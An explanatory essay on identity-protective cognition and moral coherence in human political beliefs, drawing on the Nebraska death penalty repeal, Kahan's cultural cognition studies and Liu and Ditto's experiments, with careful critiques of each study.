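# Identity-protective cognition and value-driven factual beliefs in moral and political disputes

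## What does it mean for a factual belief to follow a value?

People who disagree about the death penalty, gun control or immigration usually disagree about the facts as well, and each side tends to accept facts that suit its values. One prominent explanation is identity-protective cognition, the idea that people reason about evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. Some researchers instead attribute the pattern to people's prior beliefs, to the sources they trust, or to survey answers that express loyalty rather than belief.

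A 2015 debate in Nebraska is a clear example. On 20 May the state's legislature voted 32 to 15 to replace the death penalty with life imprisonment. Governor Pete Ricketts, a Republican, vetoed the bill six days later. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Senators override veto; death penalty repealed*, senators then overrode the veto by 30 votes to 19, with exactly the number of votes they needed.

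When he vetoed the repeal, Ricketts, a Catholic, said the death penalty was consistent with both the Catholic catechism and public safety (The Huffington Post, 2015). Nebraska's Catholic bishops supported repeal, saying that capital punishment does not deter crime, make the state safer or promote the common good (*Nebraska Death Penalty Repealed with Outspoken Christian Support*, Christianity Today, 2015). Jason Emerson, an Episcopal priest who had started a petition against the veto, told The Huffington Post that the governor was going "against the data". Ricketts later campaigned to restore the penalty and argued that a prisoner already serving life has nothing to lose by killing a guard (*Death Penalty and Electoral Politics*, Penn State Law Review). Voters overturned the repeal in 2016.

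The evidence on deterrence did not justify much confidence on either side. Three years earlier, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the American studies published since 1976. Its report, *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), noted that some studies concluded that executions save large numbers of lives and others that executions increase homicides. According to the National Academies' *Current Research Not Sufficient to Assess Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty* (2012), the committee judged that, overall, the studies provide no evidence for or against an effect on homicide rates. Opponents of the penalty did have expert opinion on their side. The Death Penalty Information Center, a group often critical of capital punishment, cites a figure that 88% of leading criminologists did not believe it deters homicide. But the bishops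 claimed that the penalty does not deter, which is a stronger claim than that there is no good evidence that it does.

In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, the psychologists Liu, Wojcik and Ditto use the Nebraska debate to illustrate a general habit of believing that morality and the evidence favour the same position. Each camp believed that both favoured its side, so neither camp had to weigh one against the other. Press reports and the legislature's summary quote nobody who said that the death penalty is wrong even though it saves lives, or right even though it saves none. Politicians have tactical reasons to avoid such concessions, so the debate alone cannot show what any of them privately believed.

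### Factual beliefs, values and verdicts

A factual belief is about how the world is, and evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. A value is a view about how the world ought to be, or about what is right or wrong. "Executions reduce the murder rate" expresses a factual belief, even if nobody ever settles it, while "Murderers deserve to die" expresses a value. Political language often mixes the two. When Ricketts said that repeal would signal to criminals that Nebraska was soft on crime, he was both predicting how criminals would react and voicing disapproval.

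The economists Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) make the same distinction in *Motivated political reasoning*, but add that values cannot be objectively true or false and that people can only endorse or oppose them. Many philosophers disagree because they think some moral claims are true. The psychological research does not depend on who is right.

In the ordinary picture of moral and political judgement, values and factual beliefs are separate inputs that together produce a verdict. Suppose two people both think the state may execute murderers only if doing so saves innocent lives. One supports the death penalty because she believes executions deter murder, and the other opposes it because he believes they don't. Their dispute is entirely about facts, so good evidence should end it. Two other people might agree that executions deter nobody and still disagree about the death penalty, because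 one of them thinks murderers deserve death whatever the effect on crime. Senator Jim Scheer also argued from what murderers deserve during the override debate.

If the inputs are separate, we would expect many people to hold mixed positions, such as believing that the death penalty works but is wrong, or that it is useless but deserved.

In the reverse picture, the moral verdict comes first and shapes the factual beliefs. A person who feels that executions are wrong finds it easier to believe that they deter nobody, cost a lot of money and often kill innocent people. Liu and colleagues call this tendency moral coherence. People come to believe that acts they find wrong also have bad consequences, and that acts they find right have good ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the factual beliefs change because gut moral reactions are hard to change, while estimates of an act's harms and benefits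 are usually uncertain enough to adjust. Their example is a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path. A person who recoils from pushing him may begin to doubt that one body could stop a trolley.

### What a correlation leaves open

Values and factual beliefs go together. In an online experiment with 1,863 Americans in January 2020, Barron and colleagues found them aligned in all six areas they asked about, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. At least three causal accounts could explain this alignment.

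One account is the ordinary view that facts shape values. Someone who reads that executions prevent murders may come to regard them as right for that reason. In a population of such people, moral views would correlate strongly with beliefs about deterrence, even though nobody had reasoned from the moral view to the factual belief. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to their own survey findings, and grant that their respondents might simply be good consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

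A person's moral view may also come first and shape their factual beliefs by influencing which evidence they look for, remember or find persuasive.

On a third account, a common source shapes both the value and the factual belief. A party, a church or a trusted news source may supply a moral view together with the factual claims that support it. A voter who hears from the same broadcaster that executions are barbaric and that they do not deter may accept both claims without deriving either from the other. But such loyalties do not always predict which side people take. In Nebraska's dispute over repealing the death penalty, the governor and the bishops belonged to the same church but took opposite sides. The repeal's sponsor, Senator Ernie Chambers, credited its success to conservative colleagues, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislature overrides Ricketts' veto, abolishes Nebraska's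 death penalty* (2015).

All of these processes may operate in one person, and they can reinforce each other. For example, a moral conviction may lead someone to a news source, which then supplies further facts and convictions. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these processes. The most direct way to distinguish them is with an experiment that changes people's moral views, or brings those views to mind, and then measures their factual beliefs.

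### Motivated reasoning

People cannot ordinarily believe something just by deciding to, so the claim that values shape factual beliefs needs a mechanism. The most influential account is by the psychologist Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. The term "motivated reasoning" is usually reserved for reasoning in which the directional goal dominates.

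Accuracy goals generally make people more careful. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who were told beforehand that they would have to justify their judgements relied less on the evidence they saw first. People who were told only after seeing the evidence were as biased as those who were never told, which suggests that the goal affects how people take in information, not merely how cautiously they answer.

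Directional goals work through the same mental processes. In Kunda's account, a person who wants to reach a conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. The person does not notice that the search is selective, and so keeps an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows from earlier researchers. People who cannot build a plausible case will often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Motivated reasoning can therefore influence beliefs most easily where the evidence is mixed or technical, as it is on deterrence.

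Critics in the 1970s objected that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might reject unwelcome evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe, and they might do the same if they had no stake in the matter. Kunda designed one of her experiments to answer this objection. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers were about equally convinced. If prior beliefs about caffeine explained the women's doubts, men who consumed a lot of caffeine should have shared them. This argument assumes that men and women started with similar beliefs, which is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it.

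### The 1979 death penalty study

Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) is the classic demonstration in a political dispute. It predates Kunda's review and concerns capital punishment, the issue that later divided Nebraska. The researchers selected 48 undergraduates, half of them firm supporters and half firm opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

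For each study, the students first read a card stating only the finding and rated how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and criticisms of it, rated the study's quality and persuasiveness on a scale from −8 to 8, and again reported any change in their views. In the original figures, reprinted by Guess and Coppock (2020), supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 for how well the researchers had conducted it, and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents rated both studies below zero on average, but gave the pro-deterrence study a much lower score (−2.1) than the anti-deterrence study (−0.3).

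The students' reports of how their belief in deterrence had changed are more surprising:

| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence study, finding only | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Anti-deterrence study, finding only | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |

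Both groups shifted their beliefs toward the evidence when they had read only a study's finding. After they read the details and criticisms, supporters reported believing more strongly in deterrence and opponents less strongly, whichever study they had read. Kunda reads this as evidence that people accept unwelcome findings only when they cannot refute them. Lord and colleagues concluded that showing the same mixed evidence to both sides of a public debate may drive them further apart.

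That conclusion has not held up well. One weakness is that the students reported their own change of mind. According to Guess and Coppock, later researchers who compared opinions from before and after people saw the evidence did not find the groups moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

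The other weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Every student saw one study on each side, so the design could not show the effect of either study on its own. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* presents three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. In the capital punishment experiment, 686 people were randomly assigned to read two reports, modelled on the original materials, that favoured deterrence, opposed it, were inconclusive, or differed in their conclusions. Supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. People who read two reports in favour of deterrence ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in it than people who read two against, and the shift was almost the same size in both camps. Yet when Guess and Coppock used the 1979 methods to analyse only the participants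 who had seen one report on each side, they closely reproduced the old results. The original data were sound, but the design could not support the claim that evidence had pushed the two sides apart.

The uneven treatment of evidence is much better established. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, work harder to refute them and judge them weaker. It is less clear that a motive causes this. Kunda conceded that the 1979 students may have rated the study that challenged their views lower because it seemed implausible given what they already believed. A physicist would doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine for much the same reason. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can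 move further apart in their views after seeing the same studies.

### Identity, self-interest and ignorance

Identity-protective cognition is a kind of motivated reasoning whose directional goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to, such as a party, a church or a circle of like-minded people. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the idea as part of cultural cognition, a theory of how shared values shape beliefs about risk. Identity-protective cognition is narrower than moral coherence, because someone can fit the facts to a moral conviction that no group shares.

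Self-interest is a different motive. The women in the caffeine experiment had a personal stake in the article being wrong, since their own health was at risk. An ordinary Nebraskan gains or loses very little by being right about deterrence, and one person's opinion will hardly affect whether the state carries out executions. Disagreeing with one's congregation or party on the subject may still have social consequences. Barron and colleagues found some support for treating the two motives separately. In their study, people who knew they were about to decide whether to donate to related charities did not adjust their beliefs to excuse themselves from giving.

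It is not always easy to tell whether a belief protects an identity or some other interest. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss a coffee drinker who doubts a study on the harms of coffee. The doubt may protect a daily pleasure, the person's sense of being a coffee drinker, or both. They consider it an open question whether motivated reasoning ever occurs without involving identity.

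Ignorance involves no motive. A person who has never read anything about deterrence may guess, and if everyone guessed, errors would not line up with political sides. When errors do line up, something besides guessing is involved, though it may only be one-sided sources. Someone who reasons to protect an identity can be well informed. The students in 1979 made good objections about small samples and missing controls, but they applied them mainly to the study they disliked.

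If ignorance causes a dispute, information should shrink it. Nebraskans who learned what the deterrence studies do and do not support should have moved closer together. But if values cause the factual beliefs, information may not have that effect. People may find reasons to reject it, or they may accept it and keep their verdict because it never rested on that fact. Nebraska's senators were also arguing about whether long appeals harm victims' families, whether the system wasted taxpayers' money and whether the state might execute an innocent person, so a senator who gave up a claim about deterrence could have found another reason to vote the same way.

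## How does group membership shape beliefs about risk?

Kahan developed the theory of cultural cognition to explain why disputes about unrelated dangers divide people along the same lines. Americans who worry about climate change also tend to worry about private gun ownership, although evidence about one has no bearing on the other. He argues that people form beliefs about danger that fit their group's values, mostly without noticing.

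The idea comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people in any society face more dangers than they can attend to, and single out those that discredit conduct they already condemn. Douglas had classified ways of life by how far rank and role dictate what people may do and by how tightly a group binds its members. Kahan used the same two dimensions, but to measure individuals' attitudes in surveys. He added motivated reasoning to explain how an attitude about society could produce a belief about a physical hazard.

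### The two worldview scales

The first scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People at the hierarchical end think authority should follow fixed social roles, such as those tied to gender, class or race, and egalitarians object to such ranking. The second scale runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without help or interference, while communitarians think society should look after everyone's welfare and may limit individual choices to do so.

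Researchers place people on the scales by asking how far they agree with a series of statements. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, put such statements to 1,540 Americans. For example, respondents scored as more egalitarian if they agreed that inequality between rich and poor, whites and people of colour, and men and women should be dramatically reduced. They scored as more communitarian if they agreed that government should limit people's choices when those choices get in the way of what is good for society.

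The two scores together give four types. A "hierarchical individualist" is anyone in the top half of the sample on both scales, and an "egalitarian communitarian" is anyone in the bottom half on both. These labels sound more extreme than the people they describe. In the 2012 survey, the average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic.

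Which types of people disagree about a risk depends on the issue. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and widespread fear of pollution would justify restricting both. Egalitarian communitarians blame commerce for inequality and find it easier to believe that industry is dangerous. Disputes about abortion or gay people in the military set hierarchical communitarians against egalitarian individualists. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) used the two scales rather than a single left–right measure because they suspected that it hides such differences.

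The psychologist Sander van der Linden objects that the scales already include some of the opinions they are meant to explain. Someone who agrees that government should restrict choices for the common good has come close to endorsing regulation, so we learn little from finding that the same person wants to regulate emissions.

Kahan replies that the statements only indicate an underlying disposition, much as several symptoms can indicate one illness. The sample statements mention neither the climate nor nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues also found a larger gap over climate risk between the two types than party and ideology would predict even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. That finding doesn't fully answer van der Linden, because questions about equality and regulation may measure political opinion more precisely than a party label does. The objection is much weaker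 against experiments. If researchers show the same evidence to people with the same worldview and vary only which side it appears to favour, overlapping survey questions cannot explain why those people react differently.

### The white male effect

Many surveys have found that white men worry less than women and members of minorities about a wide range of dangers, including pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that identity-protective cognition explains this "white male effect".

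Some researchers thought the existing explanations for why white men worry less about risks than women and minorities do were weak. If the reason were that women and minorities knew less science, the gap should disappear among people with equal education, but it persists, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. Women's role as carers could not explain why Black men rate risks much as women do. Feeling politically powerless makes people more worried, but race and gender still predict their worries after researchers allow for it.

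According to *White male fearlessness is explained* (2007), a news summary, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,800 people about risks related to the environment, gun ownership and abortion. Race and gender made a difference only in combination with particular worldviews. In 2013, Kahan wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group, that white men who were both hierarchical and individualistic were so sceptical of environmental and gun risks that they made white men as a whole seem less worried than everyone else. These men made up less than a sixth of the population. Among egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical communitarians, white men were no less worried than other people.

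Kahan and colleagues attribute these men's scepticism to their social roles. A hierarchical worldview assigns different roles to men and women, and some of the men's roles involve supposedly dangerous activities. If owning a gun or running a factory earns a man respect among his peers, the claim that guns or factories are harmful threatens his standing. The researchers expected other groups to be just as defensive about activities central to their own roles.

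In Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, conservative white men similarly worried less about environmental problems than other Americans, even after researchers accounted for the separate effects of ideology, race and gender. But neither set of surveys measured threats to identity. Men with these worldviews may also earn more from industry or trust different news sources, and either could lower their estimates of risk.

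### Who counts as an expert, and what a film shows

Experiments test the mechanism more directly. In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published a study of whom people regard as a scientific expert. About 1,500 American adults imagined that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed risk, and judged whether its author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The fictional authors had excellent credentials, including a doctorate, a university post and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The books concerned climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly varied whether an extract from each book described the risk as high or low.

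The author's credentials stayed the same, but whether people considered him an expert depended heavily on his conclusion. When the climate author described the risk as established, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. When he described the evidence as unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were more than 50 points less likely to do so. Someone who counts experts this way will conclude that most of them agree with their side. However, prior beliefs could also explain this result, as they could in the 1979 death penalty study.

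In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked about 200 Americans to act as jurors in a case brought by protesters whose demonstration the police had broken up. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the entrance to a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. All the jurors watched the same film of the demonstration. Half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the policy that barred openly gay people from serving.

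Kahan took the idea for his protest study from a 1950s experiment in which students from two rival colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams. Students at both colleges were much more likely to see mistakes in the penalties given against their own side. Finding suitable footage for the protest study was harder, because it had to pass for either an abortion protest or a recruitment protest, and the two kinds of protesters tend to look different. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the team used scenes from a 2009 visit by the Westboro church, a group known for preaching against gay people. The visit had drawn large counter-demonstrations. A test on judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe the footage showed either kind of protest.

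The share of jurors who said that the protesters had blocked pedestrians was:

| Worldview | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

The comparison across each row addresses the concern about circular scales. Hierarchical communitarians in the two conditions gave similar answers to the worldview questions and watched the same film, yet differed by 35 points on what the protesters had done. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in people's faces followed a similar pattern.

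About 200 jurors were spread over eight cells, so each percentage is based on roughly 25 people and is imprecise. Two people might also see the same crowd in the same doorway and disagree about whether it "blocked" the entrance, and a juror who already wants the protesters to lose has a reason to choose the harsher description. The experiment shows that sympathies affect the facts jurors report, which is what matters in a trial, but it is less certain whether they affect what jurors perceive.

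### Why conforming might pay

Kahan's account of why people treat factual questions as matters of group loyalty grew out of a dispute with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein had blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking, and wanted to shift decisions to expert agencies insulated from politics. Kahan and his co-authors replied that a general weakness in human reasoning cannot explain the many disputes that set one part of the public against another. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a product of limited reasoning. In his view, officials should respect people's values but may ignore their factual mistakes.

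If Sunstein was right, people who know more science and reason more carefully should rely less on what their group thinks, and those with different worldviews should disagree less. The 2012 climate survey tested this prediction. Respondents took a science quiz, which asked, for example, whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. They also rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

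Worldview made a large difference to how people rated the risk of climate change. Hierarchical individualists gave it an average of 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians gave it 7.4. Scientific knowledge and numeracy made very little difference, and the gap was slightly wider among people who scored higher on them. Egalitarian communitarians with higher combined scores were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also grew with scientific knowledge and numeracy.

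These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. The survey gives good reason to doubt that better science education alone would bring the two sides together, but weaker reason to think that education drives them apart. It also cannot show that skill causes the wider gap, since people who know more science may also follow politics more closely and know better which position their side holds. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) later tested the role of numeracy in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, using an experiment with data about a skin cream and gun control.

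Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by what an individual stands to lose. Their argument starts with cases where accepting or rejecting a factual claim has come to show which group a person belongs to. Most claims never take on this meaning. Americans have not split into camps over the side effects of antibiotics or the hazards of power lines, and people who are ill or whose car breaks down generally find a competent expert and follow the advice.

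When a belief signals membership in a group, members who reject it risk being shunned. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who expresses anxiety about climate change may find that colleagues avoid him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax can expect similar treatment. Being wrong about climate change does almost no harm to either of them, because no single voter or consumer can noticeably change the climate. Each person therefore does better by believing what the people around them believe, whether or not it is true.

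A democracy in which everyone defends their own group's position on risk may fail to recognise a real danger, and then everyone suffers. Kahan and colleagues call this the "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the standard example of a shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal. On this account, a scientifically literate person is better at finding evidence for the group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

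Kahan and colleagues presented this argument as their best provisional interpretation and called for experiments to test it. The refinery worker and the professor are imaginary, and the survey did not measure whether dissenters lose friends. They relied on older research on motivated reasoning and did not assume that anyone calculates the consequences of dissent.

The argument also doesn't explain why people would change their beliefs and not just what they say. The refinery worker could keep his friends by staying quiet about climate change or pretending to agree with them. The theory needs a further premise, such as that people find it hard to feign an opinion for years. It also assumes that people respond mainly to consequences for themselves. Someone who cares about strangers might think that even a tiny chance of affecting climate policy is a good reason to get the facts right.

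### Changing what a fact stands for

If people resist a fact because of what accepting it would imply about them, they should resist it less when accepting it implies something different. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering is large-scale intervention in the environment to offset some effects of climate change, for example by spraying clouds to make them more reflective.

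Participants first read one of three news stories. In the anti-pollution story, scientists demanded stricter limits on emissions, and the pictures showed smokestacks and a "save the climate" banner. In the geoengineering story, scientists called for more investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The control story was about developers paying for traffic lights. All participants then read an article, adapted from real papers, reporting that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought and that planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster. They rated whether the article was convincing, whether its authors were biased and whether policymakers should wait for more studies.

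Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the article after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the anti-pollution story. Hierarchical individualists who read the geoengineering story rated the article 0.17 points higher on the researchers' combined scale than those who read the anti-pollution story. Egalitarian communitarians who read the geoengineering story rated it 0.20 points lower than those who read the anti-pollution story. So about half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians being more sceptical of the climate evidence.

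The division after the geoengineering story was also about as large as in the control group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hostile symbols can widen disagreement than that friendly ones can narrow it. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, since people always hear about climate science alongside some proposal for dealing with it. That is a fair defence of the comparison. But the gap in participants' broader beliefs about climate change did not differ significantly between the three groups, so any benefit was limited to how they judged one article.

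The English sample also helps test how well the scales work outside the United States. Worldviews divided English participants over climate change, but less than they divided Americans, and the choice of news story had a smaller effect on them. Connor and colleagues measured the same two dimensions of worldview in 746 participants, most of them British. Participants tended to interpret data about an immigration policy in line with their worldviews, but the more numerate were no more divided than the rest. The sample was less than half the size the researchers had planned, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

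Under Kahan's theory, an issue can signal group identity in one country and be an ordinary technical question in another, so weaker results abroad do not contradict it. This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds no division can always conclude that the issue had no cultural meaning in that country. Researchers could test the theory more strictly by establishing what an issue means to each group before measuring what its members believe.

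### Knowing the science and professing it

Kahan later argued that researchers often misread survey answers about contested science. When asked "Is human activity warming the planet?", people may answer to express their identity rather than what they know. Kahan claims that many people who answer no can accurately report what climate scientists have concluded.

The simplest evidence comes from survey questions about evolution. In a 2004 survey for the US National Science Foundation, 42% of Americans agreed that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution", 74% agreed. Many religious respondents evidently knew what the theory says but did not want to endorse it.

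Kahan applied the same technique to climate change in a 2015 study. His test asked what climate scientists believe, so that people could answer correctly without stating their own views. Respondents on the left and right gave similar answers. Most knew that scientists hold carbon dioxide responsible for rising temperatures, and most also made the same mistakes, such as thinking that scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer. People with better general scientific knowledge did better on the test whatever their politics. Yet when Kahan asked whether human activity is in fact causing global warming, the high scorers split sharply along political lines.

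This result is in tension with the 2011 experiment, in which people on each side mainly counted those who agreed with them as experts. It also seems at odds with the Cultural Cognition Project's *Kahan on Cook et al*, where Kahan says that Americans remain divided about the state of scientific opinion despite a decade of publicity for the consensus. One possible explanation is that "most scientists agree" has become a partisan slogan, while a question about what climate scientists think carbon dioxide does still sounds like a factual quiz question. If so, small changes in wording can determine whether a survey measures knowledge or allegiance.

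The test does not show that people who reject human-caused warming privately accept it. A person can know what climate scientists believe and sincerely disagree, just as an atheist can pass an exam on Catholic doctrine.

Kahan's other evidence is behavioural. He points to farmers who deny that humans are changing the climate but adapt their methods to changing conditions, and to residents of south-east Florida, who are divided over climate change but have supported local measures against rising seas. Both groups would suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which fits the argument about personal consequences. However, a farmer can prepare for drier summers, and a Floridian for higher tides, without any view about what is causing them.

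## Do moral judgements change what people believe about consequences?

A person can think that the death penalty is wrong and also that it saves lives. Liu and colleagues argue that people find such a position uncomfortable and rarely hold it. Their theory of moral coherence builds on the work of the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued in the 1950s that people dislike inconsistency among their beliefs and tend to revise something to remove it.

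The theory allows either belief to change, but Liu and colleagues expect the factual one to change more often. They call the result "motivated consequentialism". People defend a policy by its costs and benefits, but their moral judgement has already influenced how they estimate those costs and benefits.

The theory therefore predicts that people will deny trade-offs. Opponents of a policy should believe both that it achieves little and that it does a lot of harm, even when the two questions are unrelated. This should hold even for people who say that consequences don't matter to their judgement. Someone who thinks executions would be wrong even if they prevented murders doesn't need a view on deterrence, but the theory predicts that they will tend to believe executions don't deter.

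### The footbridge and four policies

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested these predictions in several ways. One study used the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants who found it inherently immoral to sacrifice him thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley than other participants did, and they expected him to suffer more pain. Philosophers usually stipulate that pushing the man would work, so that a good outcome conflicts with a forbidden act, but people who doubt that it would work face a much easier choice.

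Liu and Ditto also surveyed 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about four policies. Conservatives tend to accept two of them, capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists. The other two, embryonic stem cell research and promoting condoms in sex education, tend to appeal to liberals. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally wrong they considered each policy, and how wrong they would consider it even if it achieved its aims. They then estimated its costs and benefits.

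The pattern was the same for all four policies. For example, the more strongly people believed condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were, and the more they thought promoting condoms encouraged teenagers to have sex. Liu and colleagues later found similar patterns for marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage. People who thought same-sex marriage was right were more likely to expect economic benefits from legalising it and less likely to think it would open the way to polygamy.

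In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018) acknowledge that good consequentialists would show the same correlations. The "even if" question was meant to exclude this explanation by asking people to set the consequences aside, but respondents may not have done so. Someone who opposes condom education because she thinks it fails might also agree that it would be wrong even if it worked, just to express her opposition.

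The ordinary account less easily explains why people's beliefs about costs and benefits both line up with their moral view. Whether condoms prevent disease has no obvious connection with whether promoting them encourages sex. A moral judgement could shift both beliefs in the same direction, but so could a church or news source that makes claims about both.

Moral and factual beliefs were linked among both liberals and conservatives, but the link was stronger among conservatives. Liu and Ditto described the difference as modest. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, Kahan counts it as some evidence that conservatives are more prone to the bias, but gives more weight to other research that finds little difference between the two groups.

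### Essays about the death penalty

Liu and Ditto tested whether moral views can cause factual beliefs by trying to change people's moral views. Participants reported their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment, read an essay arguing either that it is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral, and then answered the questions again. The essays argued entirely from principle and never mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other benefit or harm.

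The essays changed people's moral views in the intended direction, and their factual beliefs changed too. People who read that the death penalty is immoral came to think it was less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the opposite essay came to believe it had more benefits and fewer harms. Because the researchers had varied the moral argument, the difference between the groups cannot be explained by people reasoning soundly from their existing beliefs about consequences to a moral judgement about the death penalty.

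However, an essay about principles can still convey information. Readers of a persuasive case against the death penalty may infer that thoughtful people oppose it, and that such people would be less likely to oppose it if it saved many lives. This would be weak evidence about deterrence, but a reader who took it into account would not be reasoning backwards from a moral verdict. An essay can also remind readers of things they already know. An argument about the value of human life, for instance, might bring to mind prisoners who turned out to be innocent.

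The essays may also have changed how much people liked the death penalty in general. People who like something often rate all its qualities more highly, just as they may assume an attractive stranger is intelligent. Liu and colleagues could accept this explanation, because they count agreement between feelings as a form of coherence. But if any source of liking has the same effect, moral judgement has no special role. Researchers could test this by adding essays that make people like or dislike a policy for reasons that are neither moral nor practical.

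Some evidence suggests that a general preference can influence moral principles as well as factual beliefs. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man for 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a black man for 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. They appealed to the rule against killing mainly when it supported the choice they preferred. In another study, on civilian deaths caused by American or Iraqi forces, conservatives were similarly selective. So when people say that an act is wrong whatever its consequences, they may be using that principle to justify a judgement they had already made.

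### Children left alone

A set of experiments on parenting deals better with the problem of implicit information. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) described children left unsupervised for a time and asked people how much danger each child was in. They varied whether an accident had kept the parent away or the parent had left on purpose, for reasons ranging from work to meeting a lover. Scientific American reported that the six studies had 1,501 participants and that the children in the stories were aged 10 months to eight years.

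People thought children left alone were in more danger when they disapproved of the parent's reason for leaving. In one story about a child asleep in a car, people rated the danger on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.47 if the parent's absence was unintentional and 8.28 if the parent was having an affair, according to Macmillan Community, a website for college teachers. Ratings for other reasons fell in between. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people think leaving children alone is dangerous and therefore immoral, and that they "also think it is immoral and therefore dangerous" (quoted in WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk?*, 2016).

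The reason for a parent's absence does carry some information about the danger to the child, but much of it suggests that accidental absences are riskier than planned ones. As Newsday's *Where are their parents?* explains, a parent who plans to leave can go over safety rules, say when they will be back and make sure the child has a phone, while a parent who is unexpectedly delayed can do none of this. A purely factual estimate of the risk should therefore be higher when the absence is accidental, yet people rated the risk lowest in those cases.

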